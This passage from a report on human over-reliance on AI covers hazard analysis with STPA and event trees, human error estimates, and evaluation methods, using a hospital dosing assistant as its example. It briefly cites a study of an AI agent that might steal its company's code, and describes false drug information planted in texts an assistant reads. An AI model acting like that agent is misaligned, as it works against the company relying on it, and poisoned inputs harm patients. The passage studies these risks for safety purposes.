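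This is the most persuasive argument for more work on over-reliance to someone who cares mainly about catastrophes, because it holds even if wrong doses would kill fewer people than a plague. But it needs evidence that reviewers become less careful, and the studies of code review only partly support that, since people reviewed a smaller share of changes but did not clearly treat AI-written code more leniently.

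### Who is responsible

Priorities also depend on who ought to do the work. A developer that regards the nurse's mistake as the hospital's problem will spend its safety budget on stopping attackers. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge responsibility by who ought to lead, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm. The experts placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governance bodies, and considered users and other affected people moderately responsible at most.

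The case for holding users responsible is strongest in the professions. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for its contents, and the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined the lawyers who had relied on ChatGPT. A nurse has a similar duty to check a dose, but may have only two minutes to do it and cannot see how often the model is wrong about that drug. Punishing the nurse also does not stop a tired colleague from making the same mistake.

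The deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, can change more. A hospital chooses its software, decides how many pharmacists work at night and can require a second signature. The experts rated deployers as highly responsible for over-reliance. The hospital's responsibility is less clear when a nurse opens a free chatbot on a phone, because the hospital did not deploy it. The hospital can forbid this, but if nurses have no better way to get a quick answer, some will probably keep using chatbots.

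Developers control a chatbot's error rate, the tone of its answers and what they disclose about both. One expert in the survey compared developers with social media companies, which the expert said should be the main focus of concern about misinformation even though individuals are responsible for what they share. Saeri and colleagues add that for the most severe risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, action by deployers or users would come too late or be too limited. That reasoning is weaker when a chatbot gives a wrong dose, because a pharmacist can still catch the error.

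Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers joint responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation where the market fails. They point out that dangerous competition in mining, meatpacking and steamboats eased once regulators made companies bear the costs of poor safety. More recently, they proposed making AI companies liable for what their agents do. This would cover an agent that deletes a hospital's records more clearly than a chatbot that gives a nurse the wrong dose, because the nurse makes the final decision. The nurse and the developer can then blame each other, since the nurse didn't check the answer and the answer looked reliable.

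## Hazard analysis that includes the user

A hazard analysis can cover both the chatbot's wrong answer and the nurse's failure to check it if analysts treat the user as part of the system. OpenAI partly did this in 2022, and researchers have since applied a more detailed method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to several AI systems.

### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

Khlaaf and colleagues began their analysis of the programming model Codex by testing what it could do, because nobody yet understood how such models fail. Codex coped with two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more, and it struggled to design software made of several modules. The team then looked for hazards from six sources:

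- the applications people might build with the model
- poor alignment, meaning behaviour that does not match what the user wants
- the design of the product and its documentation
- law and regulation
- defence and security
- effects on the economy and the environment

They also defined four losses to prevent. Three were direct harm (such as injury or damage to property), incitement or manipulation, and discriminatory harm. The fourth, "causing consequential error", occurs when information from the model leads people or institutions to make mistakes of judgement that make someone's life worse. A wrong dose that a nurse acted on would count, but a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating would not. The definition covers errors whether or not anyone intended them, so it includes a pensioner believing a scam letter written with the model.

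Each hazard gets a severity from 1 to 4. Category 1, "catastrophic", includes death and permanent total disability. Consequential errors fall into category 2 if they affect many people, 3 if they affect a few, and 4 if they do no long-term harm. An error that killed someone would still belong in category 1. Each hazard also gets a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and severity and probability together determine what the company should do.

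| Severity | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Review |
| 2: Critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Review |
| 3: Major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Review | Review |
| 4: Minor | Review | Review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

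If a risk is "unacceptable", the company must stop operations and fix the problem at once. Senior managers decide whether to accept an "undesirable" risk, and a "review" risk is acceptable once management has reviewed it.

The team listed over-reliance as a pressing hazard. Programmers might trust Codex with important work and miss safety problems they would have noticed when working by hand, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel". But the paper gives example ratings for only three hazards, none of them over-reliance: malicious people building weapons or aerospace systems (1E), Codex writing biased code (2B), and Codex adding bugs to code that already contains one (2B). The added bugs do harm only if the programmer accepts them, but the team classed that hazard as an alignment problem.

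An analyst could rate over-reliance in the same way. If programmers will probably accept some faulty suggestions, and the faults will seriously affect a few people, the rating is 3B, which is "undesirable". The weapons hazard is rated 1E, which is "acceptable with management review". On these ratings, over-reliance needs a decision from more senior people than the weapons hazard does.

The order of the two hazards depends on what the model can do. The team rated the weapons hazard as improbable because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks, but warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced. If the weapons hazard became "remote", its rating would be 1D, which is "undesirable", like over-reliance at 3B. If it became "occasional", its rating would be 1C, and the company would have to stop. A better model might also make fewer mistakes, which would move over-reliance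 from 3B to 3C, still "undesirable". Over-reliance could become "unacceptable" if the same faulty code reached many people, which would move it from 3B to 2B.

The team suggested ways to keep programmers alert, such as highlighting generated code and adding delays to encourage review, but did not establish how much each measure would lower a rating. The ratings also don't show why a programmer accepts bad code, which an analyst needs to know to choose a suitable measure.

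### How STPA works

STPA suits that question better because it examines what people know when they act. Leveson and Thomas designed it for accidents in which the parts of a system interact unsafely, even if none of them has failed.

The method describes a system as a set of control loops. A controller is a person, organisation or machine that makes decisions about something else, such as a nurse who decides on a patient's treatment. The controller takes control actions and receives feedback about their effects. It also has a process model, its picture of the current situation, and if that picture is wrong, a sensible decision can be dangerous.

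*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer turns off the thruster after landing. The legs vibrate as they unfold in the air, producing a false signal that the craft has touched down, so the computer turns off the thruster and the craft crashes. Replacing the computer with an identical one would not help, because the new one would receive the same signal. Similarly, a nurse who gives a wrong dose because a chatbot's answer looked well supported is acting on a misleading signal, and another nurse could make the same mistake.

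An analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it, so "a patient receives an unsafe dose" becomes "no patient may receive an unsafe dose".
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets.
3. They go through every control action and ask when it would be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because someone does not take it, takes it when they should not, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops too soon.
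4. They work out why each unsafe action might happen. These explanations are called loss scenarios, and the analysts use them to write safety requirements.

### A nurse with a dosing assistant

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a dosing assistant, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The main loss is injury to a patient. Two hazards could lead to it: a patient receives an unsafe dose, or receives a needed drug too late. A simple control structure has four controllers.

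| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Choose the assistant, set staffing and rules | Incident reports, audits |
| Developer | Updates the assistant, sets what it will answer | Complaints, test results |
| Pharmacist | Approves or stops a dose | Drug order, patient's record |
| Nurse | Gives, delays or withholds a dose | Assistant's answers, blood tests, patient's symptoms |

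An analysis of the model alone would cover only part of the developer's row. Including the nurse lets the analysts ask how "give a dose" might become unsafe in each of the four ways.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The nurse does not give the dose | The assistant wrongly warns that two drugs interact, and the nurse withholds an antibiotic |
| The nurse gives a dose that is unsafe | The assistant suggests too much for a patient with failing kidneys |
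| The timing is wrong | The nurse gives the next dose before seeing a blood test that would have ruled it out |
| The duration is wrong | The nurse continues a drip on advice that was correct until the patient's kidneys got worse |

The same questions can reveal under-reliance. For example, a nurse might give an unsafe dose from memory after dismissing the assistant's correct one.

The next step is to explain how one of these actions could happen, such as giving too high a dose to a patient with failing kidneys. Perhaps the nurse thinks the assistant used the patient's latest kidney test, but the hospital's record system never sent it and the assistant calculated the dose as if the kidneys were healthy. This leads to a requirement that the assistant show on screen the weight and kidney result it used, with their dates, and not suggest a dose if either is missing.

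The nurse may doubt the dose but expect a pharmacist to catch any serious mistake, even though no pharmacist works at night. The hospital could then require its drug software to hold any dose outside the patient's safe range until a second qualified person confirms it. That person should work out the dose without seeing the assistant's answer, because the same convincing explanation might mislead them both.

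Or the assistant may have been right about this drug for months, until the developer updated the model and it began to make mistakes. The nurse's trust was reasonable before the update but no longer is. To prevent this, the hospital must test every new version on a fixed set of dosing questions before nurses can use it.

None of these requirements depends on the nurse being more careful. The hospital can test them, for instance by entering an invented patient with no kidney result and checking that the assistant withholds a dose.

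A new requirement can create a new hazard. If the assistant never suggests a dose without a kidney result, a patient with a dangerous infection might wait too long for the first antibiotic, so the hospital may need an exception for emergencies. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends repeating the analysis after adding new safeguards to see whether they work.

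### What researchers found when they used STPA

Researchers have only recently started applying STPA to the most capable AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). The available studies show what the method can find, but they do not measure whether it makes users or patients safer.

Mylius applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to an AI agent that might steal code from the company using it, and compared the results with an earlier safety argument about the same situation. He found technical, human and organisational causes that the earlier argument had not addressed. That argument was a sketch and was not intended to be complete, so the comparison was not demanding. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, but he argues that a systematic search makes gaps easier to notice. Leading developers' safety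 frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts, but did not describe a structured method for finding hazards.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) studied three systems closer to everyday use. One was a Dutch hospital's experimental alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. The others were a Canadian research project on adjusting insulin doses automatically and a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. From these cases they developed a guideline called PHASE, which adapts STPA to AI.

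The sepsis alarm is the clearest example of why hazard analysis should include the user. Rismani and colleagues found that a baby could be harmed even if the model passed a test of accuracy and fairness, because a doctor might trust an imperfect alert too much or misread it. They identified 12 unsafe actions in the alarm's planned clinical use. A doctor who relied too much on the algorithm might order an unnecessary blood test or miss a diagnosis, while too many false alarms could lead doctors to ignore a correct one. The alarm was running only in the background for research, so the study does not show how often doctors would rely on it too much or ignore it.

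They also found that the control structure depends on hospital rules. If doctors may ignore the alarm, it is a source of feedback and the doctor remains in control. If the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the alarm in effect becomes a controller of the doctor. The same would be true of the dosing assistant. A hospital that ordered nurses to follow the assistant's answers could hardly blame a nurse for accepting a wrong one.

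The insulin project raised a different problem because the patient does not approve each dose. The analysis of the device in operation found 17 unsafe actions, mostly involving too much or too little insulin, and the diagram showed no direct way for the patient to send feedback to the pump or the algorithm. Over-reliance in such a system would occur earlier, when a doctor decides to prescribe the device or a patient agrees to wear it, so checking whether the patient accepts each wrong answer would miss it.

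*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI system: a robot that holds patients in position during a breast X-ray. It is for people who cannot hold the position themselves, since the radiation prevents staff from staying beside them. The researchers combined STPA with a method for finding faults in each step of a procedure. They worked with radiographers, robotics engineers, lawyers and people with experience of limited mobility.

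The analysis listed 35 unsafe actions by radiographers and patients, plus seven common errors that could happen at any stage. Excessive trust in automation was a possible cause of four of the 35 actions and one of the seven common errors. For example, a radiographer might assume that the robot had measured the patient's posture correctly and let it plan a movement while the patient was still shifting. These are counts of possibilities, so four in 35 does not mean that over-reliance would cause 11% of accidents.

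The proposed requirements change what the robot allows people to do. It must wait for a patient to settle after changing position, and mark its decisions as provisional until someone confirms them. The X-ray must stay locked until the robot's arms are still, the patient's posture is stable, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. This lock does not depend on the radiographer noticing every problem. Some other recommendations are weaker. The suggested response to one case of automation bias is "Encourage human oversight", but the hospital would have to work out how. Requiring human confirmation, another suggestion, may achieve little if a person who trusts the robot too much confirms everything. The researchers analysed a model of the procedure and plan to test the requirements later.

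### Counting harmful errors with an event tree

STPA helps analysts find ways a wrong dose can reach a patient, but it does not estimate how often this will happen. An event tree can estimate the frequency. It starts with an event, such as a nurse's question to the assistant, and traces the possible outcomes, with a probability at each branch. Engineers have long used event trees to study accidents at nuclear power stations.

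The figures in this tree are invented. The first column describes the dosing assistant when the hospital introduces it, and the second describes a more accurate version that nurses trust more and use twice as often.

| Stage | Original version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a year | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrong answers | 2,000 (2%) | 2,000 (1%) |
| Wrong answers that nurses accept | 1,400 (70%) | 1,900 (95%) |
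| Accepted errors that later checks miss | 420 (30%) | 570 (30%) |

The number of harmful errors rises by more than a third even though the assistant is wrong half as often. Doubling the use cancels out the better accuracy, so the whole increase comes from nurses accepting more of the errors. If nurses used the later version no more than the original, there would be 285 harmful errors. The 95% acceptance rate is an assumption, since experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people check better models less.

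The tree also helps managers compare remedies. To bring the later version back to 420 harmful errors, the hospital could improve its checks until they missed only about 22% of accepted errors, or it could reduce acceptance from 95% to 70%. The managers can compare the costs of a second check and a better screen without agreeing on whether the nurse or the model is at fault.

Some of the 420 errors might have happened without the assistant, and *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) classifies such cases separately. Suppose the nurses would have chosen a wrong dose on their own in 600 of the 1,400 cases. The assistant misled them in the other 800, and if checks miss 30% of those, it added 240 harmful errors. The hospital still has reason to prevent all 420, but it should not attribute all of them to the assistant.

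This tree leaves out the mistakes that the assistant prevents. If the same nurses working alone would choose a wrong dose 3,000 times a year, and later checks missed 30% of those errors, 900 would reach patients. The hospital might then be safer with the assistant, depending on how many right answers the nurses reject. To decide whether to keep it, the managers would need to compare complete trees for nurses working with and without it.

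### Where the human probabilities come from

Numbers for people's behaviour are the hardest to find. Engineers estimate them with human reliability analysis, which breaks a job into small tasks and assigns each a probability of error. They take starting figures from records of past work, experiments, simulators or expert judgement, then adjust them for conditions such as fatigue, time pressure, poor training or a confusing display.

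The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), a British method from the 1980s, does this by multiplication. The analyst starts with a basic error probability for the type of task. For each condition that makes errors more likely, the method gives a maximum effect, and the analyst judges how much of it applies:

adjusted probability = basic probability × [(maximum effect − 1) × share that applies + 1] for each condition

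For example, suppose a pharmacist working in good conditions misses 3% of wrong doses. Time pressure can multiply errors by up to 11, and the analyst judges that 40% of this effect applies on the ward, so the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. A confusing display can multiply errors by up to 3, and half of that effect applies, so its multiplier is 2. The adjusted probability is 3% × 5 × 2 = 30%, the figure used in the event tree. The numbers for the pharmacist and the display are invented, but in any such calculation the result depends heavily on judgement. If the analyst had judged that 20% of the time-pressure effect applied instead of 40%, the probability would have been 18%.

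Figures like these do not transfer easily from one workplace to another. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) cites work on marine engineering, industrial process accidents and autonomous cargo ships. A pharmacist reviewing a chatbot's answer has a different task from a ship's engineer reading a gauge. A faulty gauge may show an impossible number, whereas a chatbot can give a plausible reason for a wrong dose. The developer can also change the chatbot every few weeks, before anyone has collected enough data on the old version.

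Experiments with AI users are more relevant, but their results depend heavily on the task and the people. A hospital could get better figures by running a trial on its own wards with invented patients, though it would have to repeat the trial after major changes to the assistant.

Combining averages from separate studies can also produce the wrong total, because the errors that fool a nurse may be the same ones that fool a pharmacist. Imagine that half of the 2,000 wrong answers are fairly obvious and half are convincing. Nurses accept 45% of the obvious errors and 95% of the convincing ones, and pharmacists miss 10% and 50%. The averages are 70% and 30%, as in the original tree. But the number of harmful errors is now

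1,000 × 0.45 × 0.10 + 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 45 + 475 = 520

That is 100 more than the tree predicted. The gap would grow if the pharmacist asked the same assistant for a second opinion. Analysts therefore need to measure how often pharmacists miss the errors nurses have already accepted, which is harder than studying each group separately.

### Adding an attacker to the diagram

The same control structure can show how someone might harm a patient deliberately. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) proposes that security analysts focus less on the threat and more on the structure that left a system open to it. On the ward, an unsafe dose is the hazard whether the assistant made a mistake or a criminal planted false information in the medical texts it reads. The analysts can keep the diagram and add the attack as another possible cause of the unsafe action.

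Planted information gives the nurse a wrong picture of the patient's needs, just as an honest error does. The diagram can also include misuse in the strict sense, such as a nurse who wants to kill a patient and asks the assistant for a lethal dose. This nurse may understand the situation perfectly, and the danger comes from the nurse's goal. Mylius avoids the word "accident" in his definitions so that they also cover deliberate misuse.

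The table applies the three requirements from the nurse's case to all of these situations.

| Requirement | Honest error | Planted drug information | Nurse who intends harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the patient data used | Helps if data are missing or old | Does not help, because the patient's data are correct | Does not help |
| Have a second person confirm doses outside the safe range | Helps | Helps if the range comes from a separate source | Helps unless the second person is an accomplice |
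| Test each new version | Helps if the update caused the error | Helps only if a test question happens to reveal the false text | Does not help |

The second person's check is useful in every column, so a hospital with a limited budget has a good reason to start there. If the managers had considered only misuse, they might have spent the money on a filter for suspicious questions, which would not stop honest errors. They might have let the assistant and the drug software share one source of safe ranges if they had considered only honest errors, and a single false entry could then defeat both.

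A combined analysis still needs a threat model. An attacker who learned the safe range could plant a dose just inside it, and the software would not require confirmation. The event tree's 30% would then be far too low, because it applies only to accidental errors. Security specialists should therefore look for ways around the proposed safeguards. The hospital might also limit who can change the safe ranges and record every change.

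The method works for the scam letter too. If the loss is a pensioner's savings, the pensioner is a controller who can send money, and the letter misleads the pensioner about who is asking for it. The bank could delay a first payment to a new account and phone the customer. The developer could close the accounts of users who generate suspicious letters in bulk. If the diagram includes both the bank and the developer, the analysts can see that the bank's control would still work if the fraudster switched to another model.

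### The work involved and what it can miss

An analysis like this takes time. Mylius reports that two Google engineers spent five months working part-time on a pilot study of using STPA to keep the company's services running. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That seems worth the time for a large company, though a defect is easier to connect with an incident after the incident has happened. A small hospital may not have two engineers to spare. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks, but they would also need help from people who know the AI system and the ward.

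Analysts can save time by starting with the losses that matter most and reusing parts of a diagram. Mylius also suggests giving some of the work to language models, since STPA divides it into small tasks that a person can check. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool, which has hazards of its own. These include a report that goes out with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the results. An engineer who accepts the tool's list of hazards without checking it is also over-relying on AI. A hazard missing from the list would be especially hard to notice.

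The results also depend on what the analysts choose to include. Rismani and colleagues point out that the method is flexible enough to include users and managers in the diagram, but that a less careful analyst can leave them out. They recommend that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. Even then, a diagram of control and feedback describes some relationships poorly, such as that between a nurse and a doctor who work out a dose together rather than simply giving each other orders.

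Beginners may find it especially hard to explain why an unsafe action would happen. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. This should make omissions easier to find once the diagram exists, but it would not help much if the analysts had left the night shift out of the diagram.

General-purpose models are harder to analyse because nobody can draw a diagram for every use. When Rismani and colleagues analysed image generators, "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for identifying which hazards anyone could control, so they narrowed it to making and sharing a particular storyboard. A developer could do the same for a few common and dangerous uses of a chatbot, such as asking for drug doses. Khlaaf and colleagues recommended monitoring how people used Codex so that the company could adjust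 its filters. Similar monitoring could reveal other uses that need an analysis.

A developer that analysed dosing questions would still know little about any particular ward. The developer knows when the model will change, while the hospital knows who is on duty and how quickly a blood test comes back. If the hospital buys the assistant, it can use the contract to require both sides to share this information. If a nurse opens a free chatbot on a phone, the developer and the hospital may not know that they are parts of the same system.

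## Safety tests with ordinary users as well as attackers

The event tree for the hospital's dosing assistant needed a figure for how often nurses accept a wrong answer. The hospital can get that figure only by watching nurses use the assistant, but most safety tests are of a model alone. When people do take part, they usually play attackers.

### Three layers of testing

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) sort tests into three layers by how much of a system's surroundings they cover. Capability tests examine the AI system alone, for instance by counting how often a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong. Human interaction tests examine people using the system, such as whether nurses notice the wrong doses. Systemic impact tests examine wider effects, such as whether hospitals employ fewer pharmacists after adopting the chatbot. Two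 hospitals using the same chatbot, with the same error rate, could still differ greatly in how many patients it harms.

In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, published in October 2023, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) reported that 85.6% of the tests they found concerned the capability layer, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the search to December 2023 and covered more than 200 tests published in English. Ninety-five of them dealt with toxic content or unfair portrayals of social groups. Tests were especially scarce for harms to human autonomy and for malicious use, so misuse tests were not crowding out all others in 2023. The malicious-use category excluded hazardous information, which was counted separately, so its count probably understates the testing relevant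 to attackers.

A newer review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), covers only benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test questions. Of the 210 it examined, 81% test only for risks that the designers defined in advance, and 79% reduce safety to a pass or a fail. The review does not sort the benchmarks by layer, so it cannot show whether the 9.1% has grown. But 68% of the benchmarks use exchanges of only one message and one reply, so they cannot record what a user does next.

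Yu and colleagues also object to treating a model's refusal rate as a measure of its safety. For each type of harmful request, they multiply the share that a model answers by how common that type is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, had similar refusal rates for requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful or toxic requests (95.1%). But hateful or toxic requests are nearly three times as common, so the model would answer about 69 of them per million messages, compared with 11 about self-harm.

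The same correction for wrong doses needs one more term:

accepted errors per message = share of messages that ask for a dose × P(answer wrong) × P(user accepts | answer wrong)

The first term can come from chat records and the second from a benchmark. The third term, the over-reliance rate, belongs to the human interaction layer.

### Attackers, ordinary users and vulnerable users

In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier reviews to argue that even tests that run over several turns, or that involve people, rarely cover ordinary use. These tests tend to be red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, or an automated version of it. Red teaming can show that an attacker could extract forbidden instructions, but it does not test what happens when a nurse asks a permitted question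 and believes the reply.

Misuse testing has a similar gap. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that most tests grade a model's output in isolation, and proposes measuring which malicious tasks a person can complete with the model's help. For harm to occur, someone still has to use the model's scam letter to commit fraud, or take the wrong dose it gave. Tests for both misuse and over-reliance therefore need participants who carry a task through to the end.

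Writing a benchmark's questions for different kinds of user is an inexpensive way to broaden it. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, defined three personas for the first version of its AI safety benchmark in 2024: a typical adult, an adult with malicious intent and limited technical skill, and a vulnerable adult at risk of harm. A question about how much of a painkiller is dangerous could come from any of the three. The parent of a feverish child needs an accurate figure, a poisoner should not get help, and someone in despair needs a different conversation.

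Personas make testers consider all three people. But a persona changes only the wording of a question, so the "typical adult" in such a benchmark never decides whether to believe the answer. That first version also tested only seven of its 13 hazard categories, and it did not test specialised advice, the category closest to the nurse's dose.

Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark for one vulnerable group, American teenagers who ask chatbots about their mental health, and ran it on 2026 models. In scenarios about suicide attempts, 12.5% of each model's replies fell below the standard for a good response for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These are rough estimates. A language model graded the replies and agreed exactly with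 an expert on 77% of a sample of 30. No teenagers took part, so the benchmark estimates how many might see a poor reply but not what they would do after reading it.

### Planting errors for nurses to find

A hospital could measure over-reliance directly by planting errors in an AI assistant's suggestions. Suppose it recruits 60 nurses and gives each 20 invented patients. The assistant suggests a dose for every patient, and the researchers make two of the 20 doses wrong. Together, the nurses have 120 chances to accept an error. If they accept 72, the over-reliance rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 69%. An accurate interval would be somewhat wider because each nurse's two decisions are likely to resemble each other.

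The share of planted errors is a compromise between realism and the size of the test. If the real assistant were wrong 2% of the time, a realistic test would need 6,000 answers to produce 120 errors, or 100 patients for every nurse. Making half the answers wrong would cut that to 240 answers, and some of the wrong-advice experiments used about that rate. But nurses who see errors that often may become more suspicious than they would be on the ward.

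Recording the nurse's own answer before and after the advice shows whether the assistant changed the nurse's mind. However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation among the measures that reduce over-reliance, so asking for a first answer also reduces the over-reliance being measured. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, defend the procedure, arguing that paid participants who see the advice at once have little reason to think, which can push over-reliance artificially high. Both concerns are reasonable, so the hospital could ask a random half of the nurses for a first answer and compare the two groups. If nurses on the ward normally consult the assistant first, the event tree should use the figure from the nurses who weren't asked for a first answer.

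The test should also include new and experienced nurses, familiar and unfamiliar drugs, and quiet and hurried conditions, since an overall average could hide a dangerous combination. Stakes are harder to vary. Bo and colleagues paid bonuses for correct answers, worth up to 20% of participants' pay, but a small bonus does not closely reproduce responsibility for a patient.

Testing whether nurses grow less careful as they get used to the assistant takes more than one session. The hospital could put a few invented patients into its training system each week for three months and compare how many planted errors the nurses accept in the first week and the last. This would test the assumption behind the later column of the event tree, where acceptance rose from 70% to 95%. A second group that starts using the assistant only in the last week would help separate the effect of habit from other causes,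 such as a busy winter.

### Long conversations and partly right answers

Planted errors work best when an answer is simply right or wrong and the user makes one decision about it, which is seldom the case in chatbot conversations. In their paper on measuring over-reliance, Ibrahim and colleagues add that a user may accept an answer's reasoning but reject its recommendation.

They suggest measuring, at each turn of a conversation, how much of the AI's material the user adopts and whether an early suggestion anchors later decisions. For example, a chatbot might suggest a dose of 900 mg when the right dose is 500 mg, and a nurse might question it over four more messages and settle on 800 mg. A researcher who looked only at the last exchange would see the nurse disagreeing with the chatbot and could miss the influence of its first suggestion.

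Researchers can also plot how often people rely on a model against how often it is right, which would show whether people rely on it for the kinds of question where it is weak. To test advice about careers or relationships, researchers still need to follow up with users days or weeks later.

### What 1,298 people did with medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that tests of a model alone can mislead. In autumn 2024, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical problems, named the conditions they suspected and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they normally would. The researchers also gave the same problems directly to the models,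 then repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used their normal sources, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's, chose the right action about as often as people who used a model, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

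Part of the problem was that users left out important symptoms. The opening message gave only some of them in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, but many users did not include it in their answer. Users were poor at separating correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those users finally listed. Over-reliance and under-reliance therefore both occurred in the experiment, and a warning to trust the model less would have addressed only the over-reliance. The models are two years old, and current ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms.

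### Simulated users

The simulated patients are inexpensive and can be run repeatedly, which explains their appeal to developers who release models every few weeks. But they did much better than real people, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to people's scores on the same problems. A developer who used them to find the most dangerous topics would therefore have chosen the wrong ones.

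Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether simulated users rely on AI answers as people do. They used Rel-A.I., an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. The answers covered five subjects and sounded certain, fairly certain or doubtful. Even the best simulated user in their main comparison differed from the human acceptance rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. One model always chose to look the answer up, while another accepted 83% of doubtful-sounding answers about mathematics, compared with 15% for people. Wang and Hu used older open models and a single human experiment, so a newer model might do better, but researchers would have to check it against people first.

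The errors run in both directions, so a developer cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares how often AI agents complete tasks for real and simulated users. On the hardest tasks, where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with real ones. On moderate tasks, where the simulated rate was about 60%, the real rate was 39.0%. Real users also leave more often after a chatbot challenges them, while simulated users rarely do, according to *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026). That matters for over-reliance because someone who leaves may switch to a chatbot that agrees with them.

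Simulated users are still useful for studying how the model behaves in a long conversation. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues point out that some harmful patterns appear only after several turns, or consist of replies that look harmless individually. A simulated user can keep a conversation going long enough to reveal these patterns.

### Testing for overconfidence and sycophancy

Developers can also test a model, without users, for traits that invite over-reliance. To test for overconfidence, they compare the confidence a model expresses with how often it is right. If it is right on only 75% of the answers it calls 90% certain, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points on those answers. To test for sycophancy, they can take questions the model answers correctly, insist on a wrong answer, and count how often the model abandons its correct one. They should also object when the model is wrong,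 because a model that never changes its answers will keep its wrong answers even when a user correctly disputes them.

These tests are quick to repeat for every new version, but they don't measure how much a trait affects people. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues suggest first running an experiment to establish the link between a model's behaviour and its effect on people, then using a test of the model alone as a substitute. The Rel-A.I. results that Wang and Hu reproduce partly establish this link for confident wording. People relied on 83% to 90% of answers that sounded certain, depending on the subject, and on 6% to 15% of those that sounded doubtful. Participants never saw the complete answers, so the figures measure their willingness to rely on an answer, not how often they accepted errors.

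### How well warnings, doubt and delay work

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* sorts most measures against over-reliance into those that make users weigh the evidence themselves and those that show how certain the model is. Bo and colleagues tested both kinds on 400 people, each of whom answered two questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. GPT-4o's advice came in its normal form, with a warning to check it, with the words the model was least sure of highlighted, or as reasoning without a stated answer.

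In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tried stronger measures with an older kind of AI adviser. They made people answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. The table shows these results alongside two from the experiments on wrong advice.

| Measure | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to check the answer | Less over-reliance; better judgement of when to follow the AI, but only on the law questions | People can also ignore right answers |
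| Highlighting doubtful words | The smallest change in reliance | Users liked the system less |
| Reasoning without the answer | People stuck to their own right answers more often | Much more time |
| Answering first, waiting or asking | Less over-reliance than with explanations alone | Users gave the most effective designs the worst ratings |
| Traffic lights for doctors | Scores 7.6 points higher | Three more models have to rate each recommendation |
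| Learning the right answer after each conversation | An unreliable chatbot persuaded 21% of people instead of 48% | Somebody has to know the right answer |

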